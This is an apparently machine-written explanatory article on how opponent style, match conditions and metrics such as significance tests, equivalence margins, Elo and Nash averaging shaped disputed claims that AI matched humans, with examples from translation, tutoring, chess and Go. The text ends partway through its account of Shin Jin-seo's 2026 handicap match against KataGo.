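# Disputed claims that AI has reached human parity: how opponents, conditions and metrics changed the verdict

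## What a claim of human parity says

To claim human parity is to claim that an AI system performs a stated task as well as a stated group of humans, under stated conditions and by a stated metric. Researchers, companies and journalists have made such claims since the 1990s, first about chess, later about Go, poker, reading, speech and translation, and more recently about medicine and forecasting. Some called the system superhuman. Many of these claims did not hold up when the same system, or a closely related one, was tested against different people, under different rules or with a different metric.

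The confusion can also favour the human. On 21 July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game series against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by two games to one. 강 (2026) reported the comeback victory under the headline *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, which refers to a move that surpassed AI. Shin's handicap, a head start of two stones, appears in the photo caption but not in the headline. The headline of 观察者网's report from the same day, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), begins with the two stones. Neither outlet got the score wrong, but someone who saw only the Korean headline could easily conclude that a human can again beat a top program on even terms, which the match did not test.

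### Six parts

Anyone claiming human parity has to specify six things before others can check the claim: the system, the task, the reference group, the conditions, the metric, and the rule for calling the result. The system is a particular version running with a particular amount of computing power. The reference group is the set of humans whose performance stands for "human". In games, an opponent pool usually takes its place, made up of the players the system faced to get its win rate or rating. Conditions include time limits, handicaps, and what each side may look up. The rule, which is easy to forget, sets how many games or test items count and how big a gap has to be before the result is no longer a tie.

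Two studies specify every part of a parity claim. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, claimed that a Microsoft system translated as well as professionals. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, compared language models with human tutors who prepared students for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools.

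| Part | Hassan and colleagues | Northcutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | Microsoft's neural translation system | 13 AI tutors in each exam section, results pooled |
| Task | Translate news from Chinese into English | Teach one student for one hour |
| Reference group | Professional translators | Expert GRE tutors |
| Conditions | Bilingual raters see the source text and one candidate translation | AI tutors type in a chat, human tutors teach by live video; both know the student's earlier mistakes |
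| Metric | Rating from 0 to 100 for accuracy of meaning, then standardised | Score after tutoring minus score before, in percentage points |
| Rule | Parity if the ratings show no significant difference | Equivalence if the likely range of the difference stays within ±4.09 points |

A change in any row can change the verdict, as the system row shows in the tutoring study. The pooled AI tutors, which include cheap and open-weight models, were on average level with the humans. But in five of the seven GRE subject areas, the best AI tutor beat the human average. That second finding is weaker than it sounds, because a different model led each area, and the highest of a dozen noisy averages tends to overstate how good the top model is. A claim about "AI tutoring" and a claim about "the best AI tutor, chosen afterwards" are therefore about different systems.

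### Superhuman, expert-level, solved

Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, calls performance superhuman when a computer does significantly better than a human, who need not be outstanding. By that definition, the Microsoft system had reached both human parity and superhuman performance, since Hassan and colleagues found it level with professionals and significantly better than non-professional crowd workers.

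Chess programmers had a stronger claim in mind, "better than the best human". The reference group for that claim is one champion or a handful of them. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue faced Garry Kasparov, whereas researchers on language understanding often estimate the human baseline (the score of the reference group) naively or vaguely, and test people and systems under different conditions. The claim also only makes sense where people agree on who the champion is. In chess, the champion is whoever wins more games, but Toral notes that there is no such simple way to rank translators.

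"Expert-level" means as good as people with training or a track record in the task, but it doesn't specify which of those people. Toral asks whether a machine should have to match an average professional translator or a champion one, and the gap between the two can be wide. A system that performs at the median of a profession can accurately be called expert-level, even though it does worse than half of its members.

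In game theory, "solved" has a strict meaning that doesn't depend on human performance. A game is solved when someone has worked out its result under perfect play by both sides. The weakest kind of solution proves only the result from the opening position, while the strongest gives a best move for every legal position. Connect Four is a win for the first player, and checkers is a draw. Nobody has solved chess, although programs have long beaten every human at it. A program can therefore be far better than the best human and still lose from some positions or to some opponents. Researchers also use the word loosely. Declerck and colleagues describe how their field came to treat certain language tasks as solved once systems scored above the human baseline on a leaderboard.

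### No significant difference

Hassan and colleagues give two definitions of parity. Under the first, intuitive definition, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation and a human's to be of equivalent quality. Under the second, which they adopt, it reaches parity if human raters' scores for its translations and for the human ones show no statistically significant difference. Toral uses the same criterion. Hassan and colleagues note that parity in this sense does not mean that the machine is better or that it makes no errors, and that it holds only for one test set and one set of benchmark translations.

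To see an important difference between the two definitions, one needs to know how a significance test works. The researcher supposes that there is no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. That frequency is the p-value, and by convention 0.05 or less counts as significant. In one of Toral's comparisons, translators preferred the human version in 222 of the 432 ratings that were not ties. If they had no real preference, each rating would be like a coin toss, and 432 tosses land at least that far from an even split about 60 percent of the time. So p is about 0.6, the difference is not significant, and under the rule this counts as parity.

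A confidence interval shows how uncertain that result is. It is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in, say, 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For 222 out of 432, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 47 to 56 percent, assuming the ratings are independent. The data are therefore consistent with equal quality, but also with a modest but real preference for the human translator.

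The problem gets much worse with fewer ratings. If raters prefer the human version in 14 of 20 cases, the p-value is about 0.12, so under this rule the machine has reached parity despite losing 70 percent of the comparisons. With ten times as many ratings of the same translations and the same split, 140 of 200, the p-value falls below one in a million. The rule therefore makes parity easier to declare when a study is small or careless, which is awkward because the people running the study often built the system.

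### Testing for equality

The remedy is an equivalence test. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), a study of how people rate translations, states that "Equivalence must be demonstrated." The researcher first sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then assumes that the two sides differ by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the machine is worse by at least the margin, and the other whether it is better by at least the margin. The researcher can claim equivalence only if the data reject both possibilities. At the 5 percent level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 percent in its own tail.

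Northcutt and colleagues ran an equivalence test with 2,383 students. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 percentage points less than students with human tutors, and the 90 percent interval for that difference ran from −2.18 to 1.03, well within the margin of ±4.09 points. When the exam's two sections were tested separately, the quantitative section passed and the verbal section did not. Failing an equivalence test means that the data could not exclude a difference as large as the margin. It does not prove that the humans are better.

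The meaning of a parity claim depends heavily on the margin. Northcutt and colleagues set theirs at a quarter of a standard deviation of the students' gains, following earlier work on reading and on medical treatments. That is 4.09 points, or about one question on the 27-question test, but it is also about two thirds of the 6.15 points by which AI tutoring beat no tutoring. An AI tutor could therefore lose most of the benefit of a human one and still fall within the margin. The actual interval is much tighter and supports the narrower claim that the AI tutors were probably no more than about two points worse. However, after allowing for students who shared a tutor, the researchers had just 1.59 degrees of freedom for the comparison, a sign that their estimate of its uncertainty rests on little independent information.

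Other researchers choose the margin differently. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also reports results at 5 and 7 points so that readers can apply their own standard. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) compares agreement among human annotators with agreement in the group after a language model replaces one of them. It sets the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the variation among the humans. This bases the margin on measured human variation, but it also makes the test easier to pass where the humans are less consistent.

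An equivalence test and a significance test can also seem to contradict each other. With enough data, a researcher may correctly find both that a machine is reliably one point worse than people and that one point is well within the equivalence margin.

### Elo ratings

Games need another metric, because a win rate means little without knowing who lost. The usual choice is the Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo: a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. For players A and B with ratings R_a and R_b,

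expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Let A have a rating of 1700 and B a rating of 1500. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is 0.316. One divided by 1.316 is 0.76, so A should score about 76 points in 100 games. If A manages only 60, A's rating drops and B's rises.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would change no prediction. A rating is therefore meaningful only within the pool of players that produced it. If a program has played only other programs, its rating cannot be compared with human ratings until the two groups play each other.

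### Style and population

The formula also gives each player a single number, which doesn't account for playing style. This matters when a result is style-dependent, meaning that it changes with how the opponent plays, or how the test items are built, while the system stays the same. For example, ten club players might win 10 of 100 games against a board-game program when they play normally, then win 60 of the next 100 after a coach tells them to avoid all open fighting and wait for the program to overreach. The Elo formula would put the program about 380 points above them in the first hundred games and about 70 points below them in the second, even though the program had not changed and the players had not become stronger in general.

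A result is population-dependent if it changes with the choice of humans who serve as opponents, reference group or judges. For example, a program that summarises contracts might score 80 out of 100 on a fixed set of documents, while online workers average 72 and practising lawyers average 88. With enough documents to make both gaps significant, the program is superhuman compared with the workers but short of parity with the lawyers, and its developer could truthfully say that it "outperforms humans". The result also depends on who grades the summaries. If online workers gave the program its 80, lawyers reading the same summaries might catch errors the workers missed and give it a lower score.

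## Opponent style: chess against machines

For about fifteen years, people who said machines had caught up with humans at chess and people who denied it both had real results to cite. Programs were beating grandmasters in the late 1980s, and grandmasters were still beating the best programs in 2005. Much depended on how the human chose to play, because of how the programs picked their moves.

### Search and scoring

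A chess program of that period searched by generating each of its legal moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, up to a limited number of half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). It then scored the positions at the end of these lines with a formula that counted material, with a queen worth about nine pawns and a knight about three, and added smaller amounts for things like king safety and pawn structure. Finally, it worked backwards, assuming that each side would always choose the best move for itself, and played the move with the highest resulting score. Alpha-beta pruning let it skip lines that could not affect the choice. Most programs also had an opening book, a stored list of good opening moves.

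Chess programs needed far more computation to search deeper. A middlegame position has roughly 35 legal moves, so ten half-moves produce 35^10 lines, nearly three quadrillion. At its theoretical best, alpha-beta pruning cuts that to the square root, about 53 million positions. Deep Fritz, a commercial program that played the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, evaluated 3.5 million moves a second, according to a news report reposted by the magazine Arthur (2002). At that speed, with ideal pruning, a ten-half-move search takes 15 seconds and a twelve-half-move search nearly nine minutes. Real programs pruned harder and followed captures and checks beyond the normal limit, but each extra half-move still took several times as long to search as the one before.

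Suppose a program searches ten half-moves deep, and its opponent has a plan that wins a piece on the sixteenth. At half-move ten the material is still level, so the scoring function returns a score near zero whether or not the program has started to defend. By the time the loss comes within range, it may be too late to prevent. Programmers call this the horizon effect. It matters little in open positions full of captures and checks, where the consequences of a move usually arrive within a few half-moves and the program calculates them without error. In a closed position, where the pawns block each other and the pieces have to manoeuvre behind them, a plan can easily take ten moves by each side. The search then returns nearly the same score for a dozen different moves, and the small terms in the scoring function, which were crude, decide among them.

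### Anti-computer play

The advice to human players is therefore to keep the pawns locked, avoid tactics, exchange queens if possible, and build up an advantage slowly. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, did this in the last game of his 1996 match against IBM's Deep Blue. He improved his position move by move while Deep Blue did very little. By the end, Deep Blue's pieces were jammed in a corner, and it could move only its king without doing itself harm.

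Before Kramnik's first game against Deep Fritz, in Bahrain in October 2002, the grandmaster Karsten Müller expected him to aim for closed positions, "which are very difficult for a computer to understand" (Mueller 2002). After a draw in game 1, Kramnik won game 2 in an endgame. *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2*, published by ChessBase, the company that makes Fritz, describes how his active king and rook forced the program's pieces into passive defence. When the Fritz team resigned, the grandmaster Nigel Short complained that most spectators would not understand why, because the win still required several long variations. In game 3 Kramnik again exchanged queens early, and he gradually took apart the rigid pawn structure of the resulting middlegame.

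Fritz recovered in the second half of the match. Kramnik lost game 5 to a blunder. In game 6 he had a good position and could have played for a small advantage, but according to ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise*, he sacrificed a piece on move 19 to attack the king. The program calculated best in this kind of position. It defended, and he resigned on move 34, although later analysis suggested that he could still have drawn. The last two games were short draws, and the match ended 4–4. ChessBase summed it up as early "anti-computer chess" by Kramnik followed by "anti-human chess" by Fritz.

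Kramnik scored three points from the first four games and one from the last four, against a program whose code had not changed. The split is weak evidence about playing style, because each half had only four games and a blunder does not reflect a player's style. But games 2, 3 and 6 are consistent with the horizon effect.

Anti-computer play could handicap the human, as Kasparov found in his 1997 rematch with Deep Blue. In game 3 he played an obscure first move to get the machine out of its opening book, and drew. He later wrote that while playing anti-computer chess he "was also playing anti-Kasparov chess". The strategy also depended on predicting the machine correctly. In game 2 Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and played a quiet bishop move that kept his pieces shut in, which he thought too subtle for a computer. In game 6 he allowed a well-known knight sacrifice, expecting that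 a program would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice, and he resigned after 19 moves.

### The matches from 1996 to 2006

| Match | Score, human first | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1996 | 4–2 | Six games at slow tournament speed |
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1997 | 2½–3½ | IBM could modify the program between games; Kasparov had no access to its recent games |
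| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2002 | 4–4 | Code frozen beforehand; Kramnik practised on a copy for months and could adjourn long games overnight and analyse them with it |
| Kasparov v Deep Junior, 2003 | 3–3 | Six games at slow tournament speed |
| Kasparov v X3D Fritz, 2003 | 2–2 | Four games on a virtual board, with 3D glasses and spoken moves |
| Adams v Hydra, 2005 | ½–5½ | Hydra ran on custom hardware with 64 processors |
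| Kramnik v Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2–4 | Kramnik had a copy for about six weeks and could see the program's opening book during play; only limited changes to the book allowed |

The conditions of the 1997 match are still in dispute. Kasparov objected that IBM's team could study hundreds of his games while he could not see any of Deep Blue's recent ones. The rules also allowed IBM to change the program between games, and its developers said they did this to address weaknesses that the play had exposed. This matters a great deal in a contest that depends on style, because a weakness Kasparov found in one game could be gone by the next, whereas any weakness Kramnik found in his practice copy in 2002 would still be there in Bahrain. Kasparov also suggested that a human had intervened during game 2. IBM denied it and declined a rematch. It at first refused to give him the machine's logs but later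 published them. No one has produced evidence of intervention, and Kasparov's objection about access doesn't depend on that claim.

Even under perfect conditions, six games would not have settled whether Deep Blue was better than Kasparov. If two equally strong players draw half of their games and win a quarter each, one of them will win a six-game match about 77 percent of the time, and the margin will be two points or more in 39 percent of matches. Deep Blue's one-point victory is therefore weak evidence that it was the better player, and Kasparov's two-point victory a year earlier is only slightly stronger evidence that he was. Hydra's victory over Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, is much stronger evidence. Adams scored half a point, and on the same assumptions a player equal to Hydra would score that little only about once in 300 matches. Critics said that he had prepared less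 thoroughly than Kasparov and Kramnik, but that seems unlikely to explain five losses in six games.

The drawn matches of 2003 also contained human errors that had little to do with style. FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003) reports that in the last game against Deep Junior, Kasparov sacrificed material for the initiative, then offered a draw almost at once. The computer's team declined, then accepted two moves later. Kasparov said he was afraid of blundering. By his own account, a single mistake cost him the second game against X3D Fritz.

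Time limits also affected the results. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3. It won the four blitz games, at five minutes a side plus a few seconds a move, by 3–1, and two games at fifteen minutes a side by 1½–½. Anand won the two games at tournament speed by 1½–½, so Rebel scored 4½ of its 5 points in the faster games. Extra time helps the two sides unequally. In the idealised arithmetic above, a program needs about six times as long to search one half-move deeper, while a grandmaster with hours to think can check tactics that he would miss in a blitz game and work out a long plan. Kasparov lost to a program, Chess Genius, at rapid speed in 1994, two years before he beat Deep Blue in slow games.

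### Whom the programs played

Two 1995 events between humans and chess programs had opposite results. At the Aegon tournament in The Hague, where 48 humans and 48 programs played only against the other side, the programs won 155 to 132, scoring 54 percent. At the Harvard Cup in the United States, six grandmasters beat six programs 23½ to 12½, so the programs scored 35 percent. The programs and conditions differed somewhat, but the most obvious difference is that the Aegon field was much more mixed. The average could mislead even within one event. The programs won the 1997 Aegon tournament by three points, yet Yona Kosashvili beat all six programs he faced, and no program scored more than 4½.

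When two programs search in the same way, the one that searches a half-move deeper tends to win, because it finds everything the other finds and a little more. The extra half-move helps less against a person whose plan unfolds over twenty half-moves, so a large rating gap between two programs, measured in games against other programs, can shrink when both play people. Deep Junior's results at the Dortmund tournament in 2000 give a cleaner measure of strength against humans. It scored 4½ out of 9 against grandmasters rated about 2700 on average, which is a performance rating of about 2700. However, it did so under tournament conditions, and most of its opponents did not specialize in beating computers.

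### Non-transitivity

A made-up example shows how much the opponent pool can matter. Take a machine that scores 75 percent against ordinary masters and 25 percent against specialists in anti-computer play. In a pool that is 80 percent masters, its overall score is

0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25 = 65 percent,

and the Elo formula, applied to the pool as a whole, places it about 108 points above its opponents. In a pool that is 80 percent specialists, its score is

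0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 25 = 35 percent,

which places it about 108 points below them. The machine plays exactly the same way in both pools. Its developer and its critics could each publish a correct rating and disagree about whether it is better than people.

Suppose that the masters beat the specialists 60 percent of the time, since the specialists gave up some general study to learn about machines. The machine then beats the masters, the masters beat the specialists, and the specialists beat the machine. Such results are called non-transitive, and no single ranking fits them. Elo ratings fitted only to the first two results would put the machine 191 points above the masters and the masters 70 above the specialists. Those ratings would predict that the machine scores 82 percent against the specialists, but in this example it scores 25 percent.

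*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact condition under which Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results. For any three players, the odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first must multiply to 1. In the example, the odds are 3 to 1, 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1, and their product is 13.5. The same failure appears in the paper's real data on two partial versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and an older Go program called Zen. The version with only a value network (which estimates who is winning) beat the version with only a policy network (which proposes moves) in 70 percent of games. The policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. Adding two numbers per player to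 represent the cyclic part of the results was enough to predict the right winner in all three.

Copies of a player can also distort ratings based on averages. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 percent of the time, all three rightly get the same rating. If an identical copy of C is added, B has two opponents that it nearly always beats, and A has two that it nearly always loses to. B rises about 200 points above the average and A falls about 200 below, although nobody's play has changed.

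### Nash averaging

Their alternative, Nash averaging, uses the data to set how much each opponent counts. Two imaginary players each choose a team, which is a mixture of the contestants in some proportion. A team's payoff is the average log odds of its members beating the other team's members. The method finds a mixture that no other mixture can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, it uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each contestant's rating is its average log odds of beating the members of that mixture.

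The equilibrium gives about 16 percent of the weight to the machine and 42 percent to each group of humans, the masters and the specialists. All three receive a rating of zero. If the organisers invite a hundred more identical masters, the masters still share 42 percent of the weight and every rating stays at zero. The number of players of each kind no longer affects the ratings, provided that each kind appears at least once.

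Balduzzi and colleagues applied a method called Nash averaging to Atari video games, a standard benchmark for learning programs (agents). They took published scores on 54 games for 20 agents, including a human baseline and an agent that played at random. They rescaled the scores on each game to run from 0 to 1, then had one imaginary player choose a mixture of agents to maximise the score while another chose a mixture of games to minimise it. Papers at the time reported better-than-human performance on this benchmark, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first place with the best agents. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark leaned towards games the agents were good at and contained too few that tested specifically human skills.

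A tie of this kind is a weaker result than it sounds. All agents with any weight in an equilibrium have the same score, so the tie means that the human earned a place in the best mixture, not that the human did as well as the agents on a typical game. A large lead on a few difficult games can be enough to earn that place. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may end up judging agents on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data on others. A successor method, in *Deviation Ratings* (2025), also concentrates on hard tasks that at least some agents can solve, and it too produces ties at the top of an Atari ranking, among three or four agents depending on the version. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the result is only as good as the agents and games included, that a small change in the data can make the weights jump, and that a user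 may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

The plain average measures how well an agent does on the games somebody happened to collect, while the Nash average measures how well it does when an adversary chooses among those games. The Nash average is closer to the situation of a chess program facing a specialist. Neither measures how well the agent would do against a style of opponent that is missing from the data.

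### Why the dispute ended

Style can decide who wins only while the two sides are fairly close in strength. Suppose the machine in the example improves by 400 Elo points against every opponent, which multiplies its odds by ten. It now scores 97 percent against the masters and 77 percent against the specialists. Anti-computer play still helps by as many rating points as before, but it no longer changes the winner.

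In Bilbao in 2004, three grandmasters lost 8½–3½ to a team of three chess programs, one of which, Fritz, was running on an ordinary laptop. Three former world champions lost a second team match there 8–4 in November 2005. Ruslan Ponomariov, one of the three, beat Fritz on 21 November, the last known win by a human against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

In Kramnik's 2006 match, the older approach of slow positional play still protected him against a program that evaluated eight million positions a second, but it no longer won him games. He steered the first five games into this kind of play and drew four of them, though some commentators thought he had missed a win in the first. He lost the second by overlooking a mate in one in an even position, so the match score partly reflects a blunder that had nothing to do with the program's strength. Needing a win in the last game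 to level the match, he chose a sharp opening and lost badly.

Faster hardware was only part of the reason. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a performance rating of 2898. It searched fewer than 20,000 positions a second, against Deep Blue's 200 million. Programmers had addressed the cause of the weakness by making the search more selective and the scoring function better. Later programs that learned their scoring from millions of games handled long-term plans at least as well as people did. The interesting question became how large a handicap a human needed. In 2008 Vadim Milov, rated 2705, narrowly won a match against the program Rybka with the help of small material handicaps, but lost the part played without them.

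### Engines that give odds

In odds games, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. This handicap makes games between engines and humans competitive, and style matters again.

For a long time, ordinary engines were surprisingly bad at playing at odds, for example without a knight. An engine that starts a knight down and assumes perfect replies evaluates every line as losing, so it has little reason to choose complicated positions, where a human is likely to go wrong, over simple ones. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when it played without a knight. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, writes that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000, far below grandmaster level, at odds.

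In 2023 the developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, added a setting called contempt, which lets a user tell the engine that its opponent is weaker. The settings that Lc0 (2023) suggests for knight odds assume a gap of 250 Elo points. Contempt worked for small handicaps, but according to Lc0's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play got worse quickly with more pieces missing. The network had learned from normal games, so without a bishop it neglected pawn weaknesses that the bishop would have covered. The developers then trained a network specifically for odds, on games between the contempt version and an engine that imitates strong human play. According to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), it beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, two draws and two losses,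 at fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. The best earlier result by an engine at knight odds and that speed was three wins, eight draws and ten losses, by a later version of Komodo over three matches with grandmasters. The grandmasters were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

Joshi's experiments give the clearest evidence that strength against engines differs from strength at odds. More search makes an engine stronger in normal chess, but when Joshi had Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 23 percent at 100 positions per move to 35 percent at 800, then fell to 25 percent at 20,000. The search also looks for the opponent's best replies, so the longer it runs, the closer to perfect the opponent Leela plans against. Its choices then become more like those of an ordinary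 top engine, which are worse at odds.

Joshi's remedy, search-contempt, searches the opponent's replies normally up to a set number of visits, then freezes the share of visits each reply gets. After that, Leela searches its own moves more deeply while the imagined opponent stays as fallible as it was. With this change, the win rate rose from 37 to 58 to 82 percent at the same three settings, and the odds bots gained about 150 Elo points against people online. However, Joshi found that when both sides in ordinary chess use a low visit limit, they start to favour moves that work against weak opponents but may be objectively bad, and the quality of play drops.

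Results against people still depend on the time limits and on who plays. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, reports in Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) that Leela played 31 games without a rook against 17 players rated between 1900 and 2463. The humans had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed and still won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, a performance rating of 2321. Against the titled players alone, its performance rating was higher, at 2417. Kaufman's explanation is that Leela's settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50 percent, so when the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline.

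In three-minute games with two extra seconds a move, the same bot had a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman puts the difference between fast and slow games at about 600 points, compared with a usual estimate of 500. But the two performance figures come from very different groups of players. Most of the Jerusalem players were between 12 and 23 and probably better than their ratings, so part of the difference may be due to the players rather than the time control. Kaufman estimates that a fair match at slow speed would be against a 2400 player at rook odds or a 2600 player at knight odds.

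Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a blitz match to the knight-odds bot 14–2. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the larger handicap of a rook to make more of a difference, but he lost that match too, 9½–4½, despite having the first move in eight of the fourteen games. Before these two matches, he had drawn a match against the queen-odds bot in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

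In a public challenge in March 2026, Leela gave up its queen for a knight and played titled opponents at three minutes a side plus one second a move. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games against international masters and grandmasters. Leela often aimed for closed positions, where its opponents could not see how to win without giving back material. In 2002, it was the human players who wanted closed positions. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20–14, after a losing first day. He said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds bots beforehand had helped.

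## Match conditions: Go from 2015 to 2026

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 361 points. Stones never move, but a player who fills every empty point next to an enemy group captures it. The player who ends up with more of the board wins, and this includes territory, the empty points their stones surround. Moving first is worth about seven points to Black, so in an even game White gets compensation points called komi, now usually 6½ or 7½. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and puts two or more stones on the board before White's first move. These handicap stones work like piece odds in chess but increase in more regular steps, and players have long used them to measure the difference in strength between two people.

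Before October 2015, no program had beaten a professional Go player in an even game on the full board. By mid-2017, hardly anyone expected a human to beat the best program again. The dispute over whether humans or programs were stronger therefore lasted less than two years. People still argue about the size of the gap, and the answer depends on thinking time, hardware, preparation, the handicap, whether the program may compute while its opponent thinks, and whether the games are official.

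### What counts as a fair match

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a contest is unfair when something that should not affect the game gives one side a large advantage. It lists seven ways a human and a machine can differ: what each perceives (input), how each can act (output), experience of the game, stored knowledge such as opening books, computing power, psychology, and common sense about the world, which at the time favoured humans.

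How a program receives the game state and makes its moves hardly matters in Go, where a human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones, but it can matter a lot in video games. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches while it could observe the whole map at once, except for areas that the game hides. DeepMind then made it move a camera, as a human does, and it lost a public game to one of the same two players. One game proves little, but the change made the comparison fairer.

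Computing power and preparation are harder to equalise. People treat deeper calculation, better preparation and steadier nerves as skill in a human player, but often call them unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues show that both obvious remedies lead to absurd results. If the human may use the same aids as the program, the human could end up playing the program's moves. If the program must give up every aid that seems mechanical, nothing remains, because all of its play consists of following instructions. They conclude that only a machine equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete completely fairly.

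That is a good argument against inferring human-level intelligence from a game. It is less of a problem for the claim that a program plays Go better than people, which needs only stated conditions and some idea of how much changing them affects the result.

### AlphaGo's matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion. It won all five formal games, which gave each player an hour before a limit of 30 seconds a move applied. It won the five informal games 3–2, with the 30-second limit applying from the start. Fan did better at the faster speed, whereas Viswanathan Anand had done worse against a chess program at faster speeds. A likely reason is that AlphaGo also had less time to search. But the two sets of games differed in formality as well as speed, and chance could explain the split. If Fan's two wins were distributed at random among the ten games,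 there would be a 22 percent chance that both were in informal games.

AlphaGo's strength depended partly on its hardware. It ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards against Fan, and DeepMind found that this version beat a single-machine version in 77 percent of games, a difference of about 210 Elo points.

Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, expected to beat AlphaGo easily in March 2016. He could study its games against Fan, and Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that experts had found errors in them. But nobody outside DeepMind knew how much the program had improved since. The difference in experience was even greater. AlphaGo had learned from strong amateurs' games and then played tens of millions of games against itself. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, for 70 years would finish about 600,000.

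AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. After winning game 4, Lee said the program had two weaknesses, according to DW's *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*. It had more trouble when it played Black, and it reacted badly to an unexpected move. Lee then asked to play Black in game 5, which gave AlphaGo White, the colour he thought it played better, and he lost.

Around New Year 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo played on Go servers under accounts that did not identify it. It won all 60 games against leading professionals, almost all of them at 20 or 30 seconds a move. In May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 with three hours each. Its wins in both fast informal games and slow official ones are good evidence that reasonable changes in speed or formality would not have reversed the result.

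These results are much weaker evidence of the size of the gap. A program with a true winning rate of 95 percent would win 60 games in a row about one time in twenty, so the streak is consistent with any advantage of roughly 500 Elo points or more. The winning margins do not show the size of the gap either, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not its score, and gave up points when it was safely ahead. Ke's half-point loss in the first game is therefore not evidence that the two were close in strength.

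### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In the July 2026 match, Black had a two-stone handicap. A month later, in an interview with Lantz for *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse explained that Black would have placed one stone first anyway, so the real gain is the second stone plus the komi that White gives up. White received only half a point of komi. Morse puts the total head start at 18 to 18½ points, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts it at about 17.

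Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Game 2 lasted 4 hours 50 minutes and nearly 300 moves, so KataGo used at most about 50 minutes. Computing on Shin's time as well would have given it nearly six times as much, although it would have spent some of that on replies Shin did not play. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news item, lists the hardware as four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which a hobbyist could buy. Morse says that people who ran KataGo at home with far more search found different moves for it during game 2.

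Shin had a better chance to prepare than Lee or Ke had, or Kasparov in 1997. KataGo is open source, so he could practise against it, and Canaan and colleagues had asked whether fairness might require letting a human study an opponent this way. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* cites a 2022 study in which 37.5 percent of Shin's moves matched KataGo's recommendation, compared with 28.5 percent for the average professional.

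In game 1, on 17 July, KataGo opened with a very unusual move. Shin took it as a sign that the program would try to trick him rather than play the best moves, and he became too defensive. Later he felt he had to make up for this, started a fight in the centre and lost. He had hoped to win all three games, but now thought that even one win would be hard.

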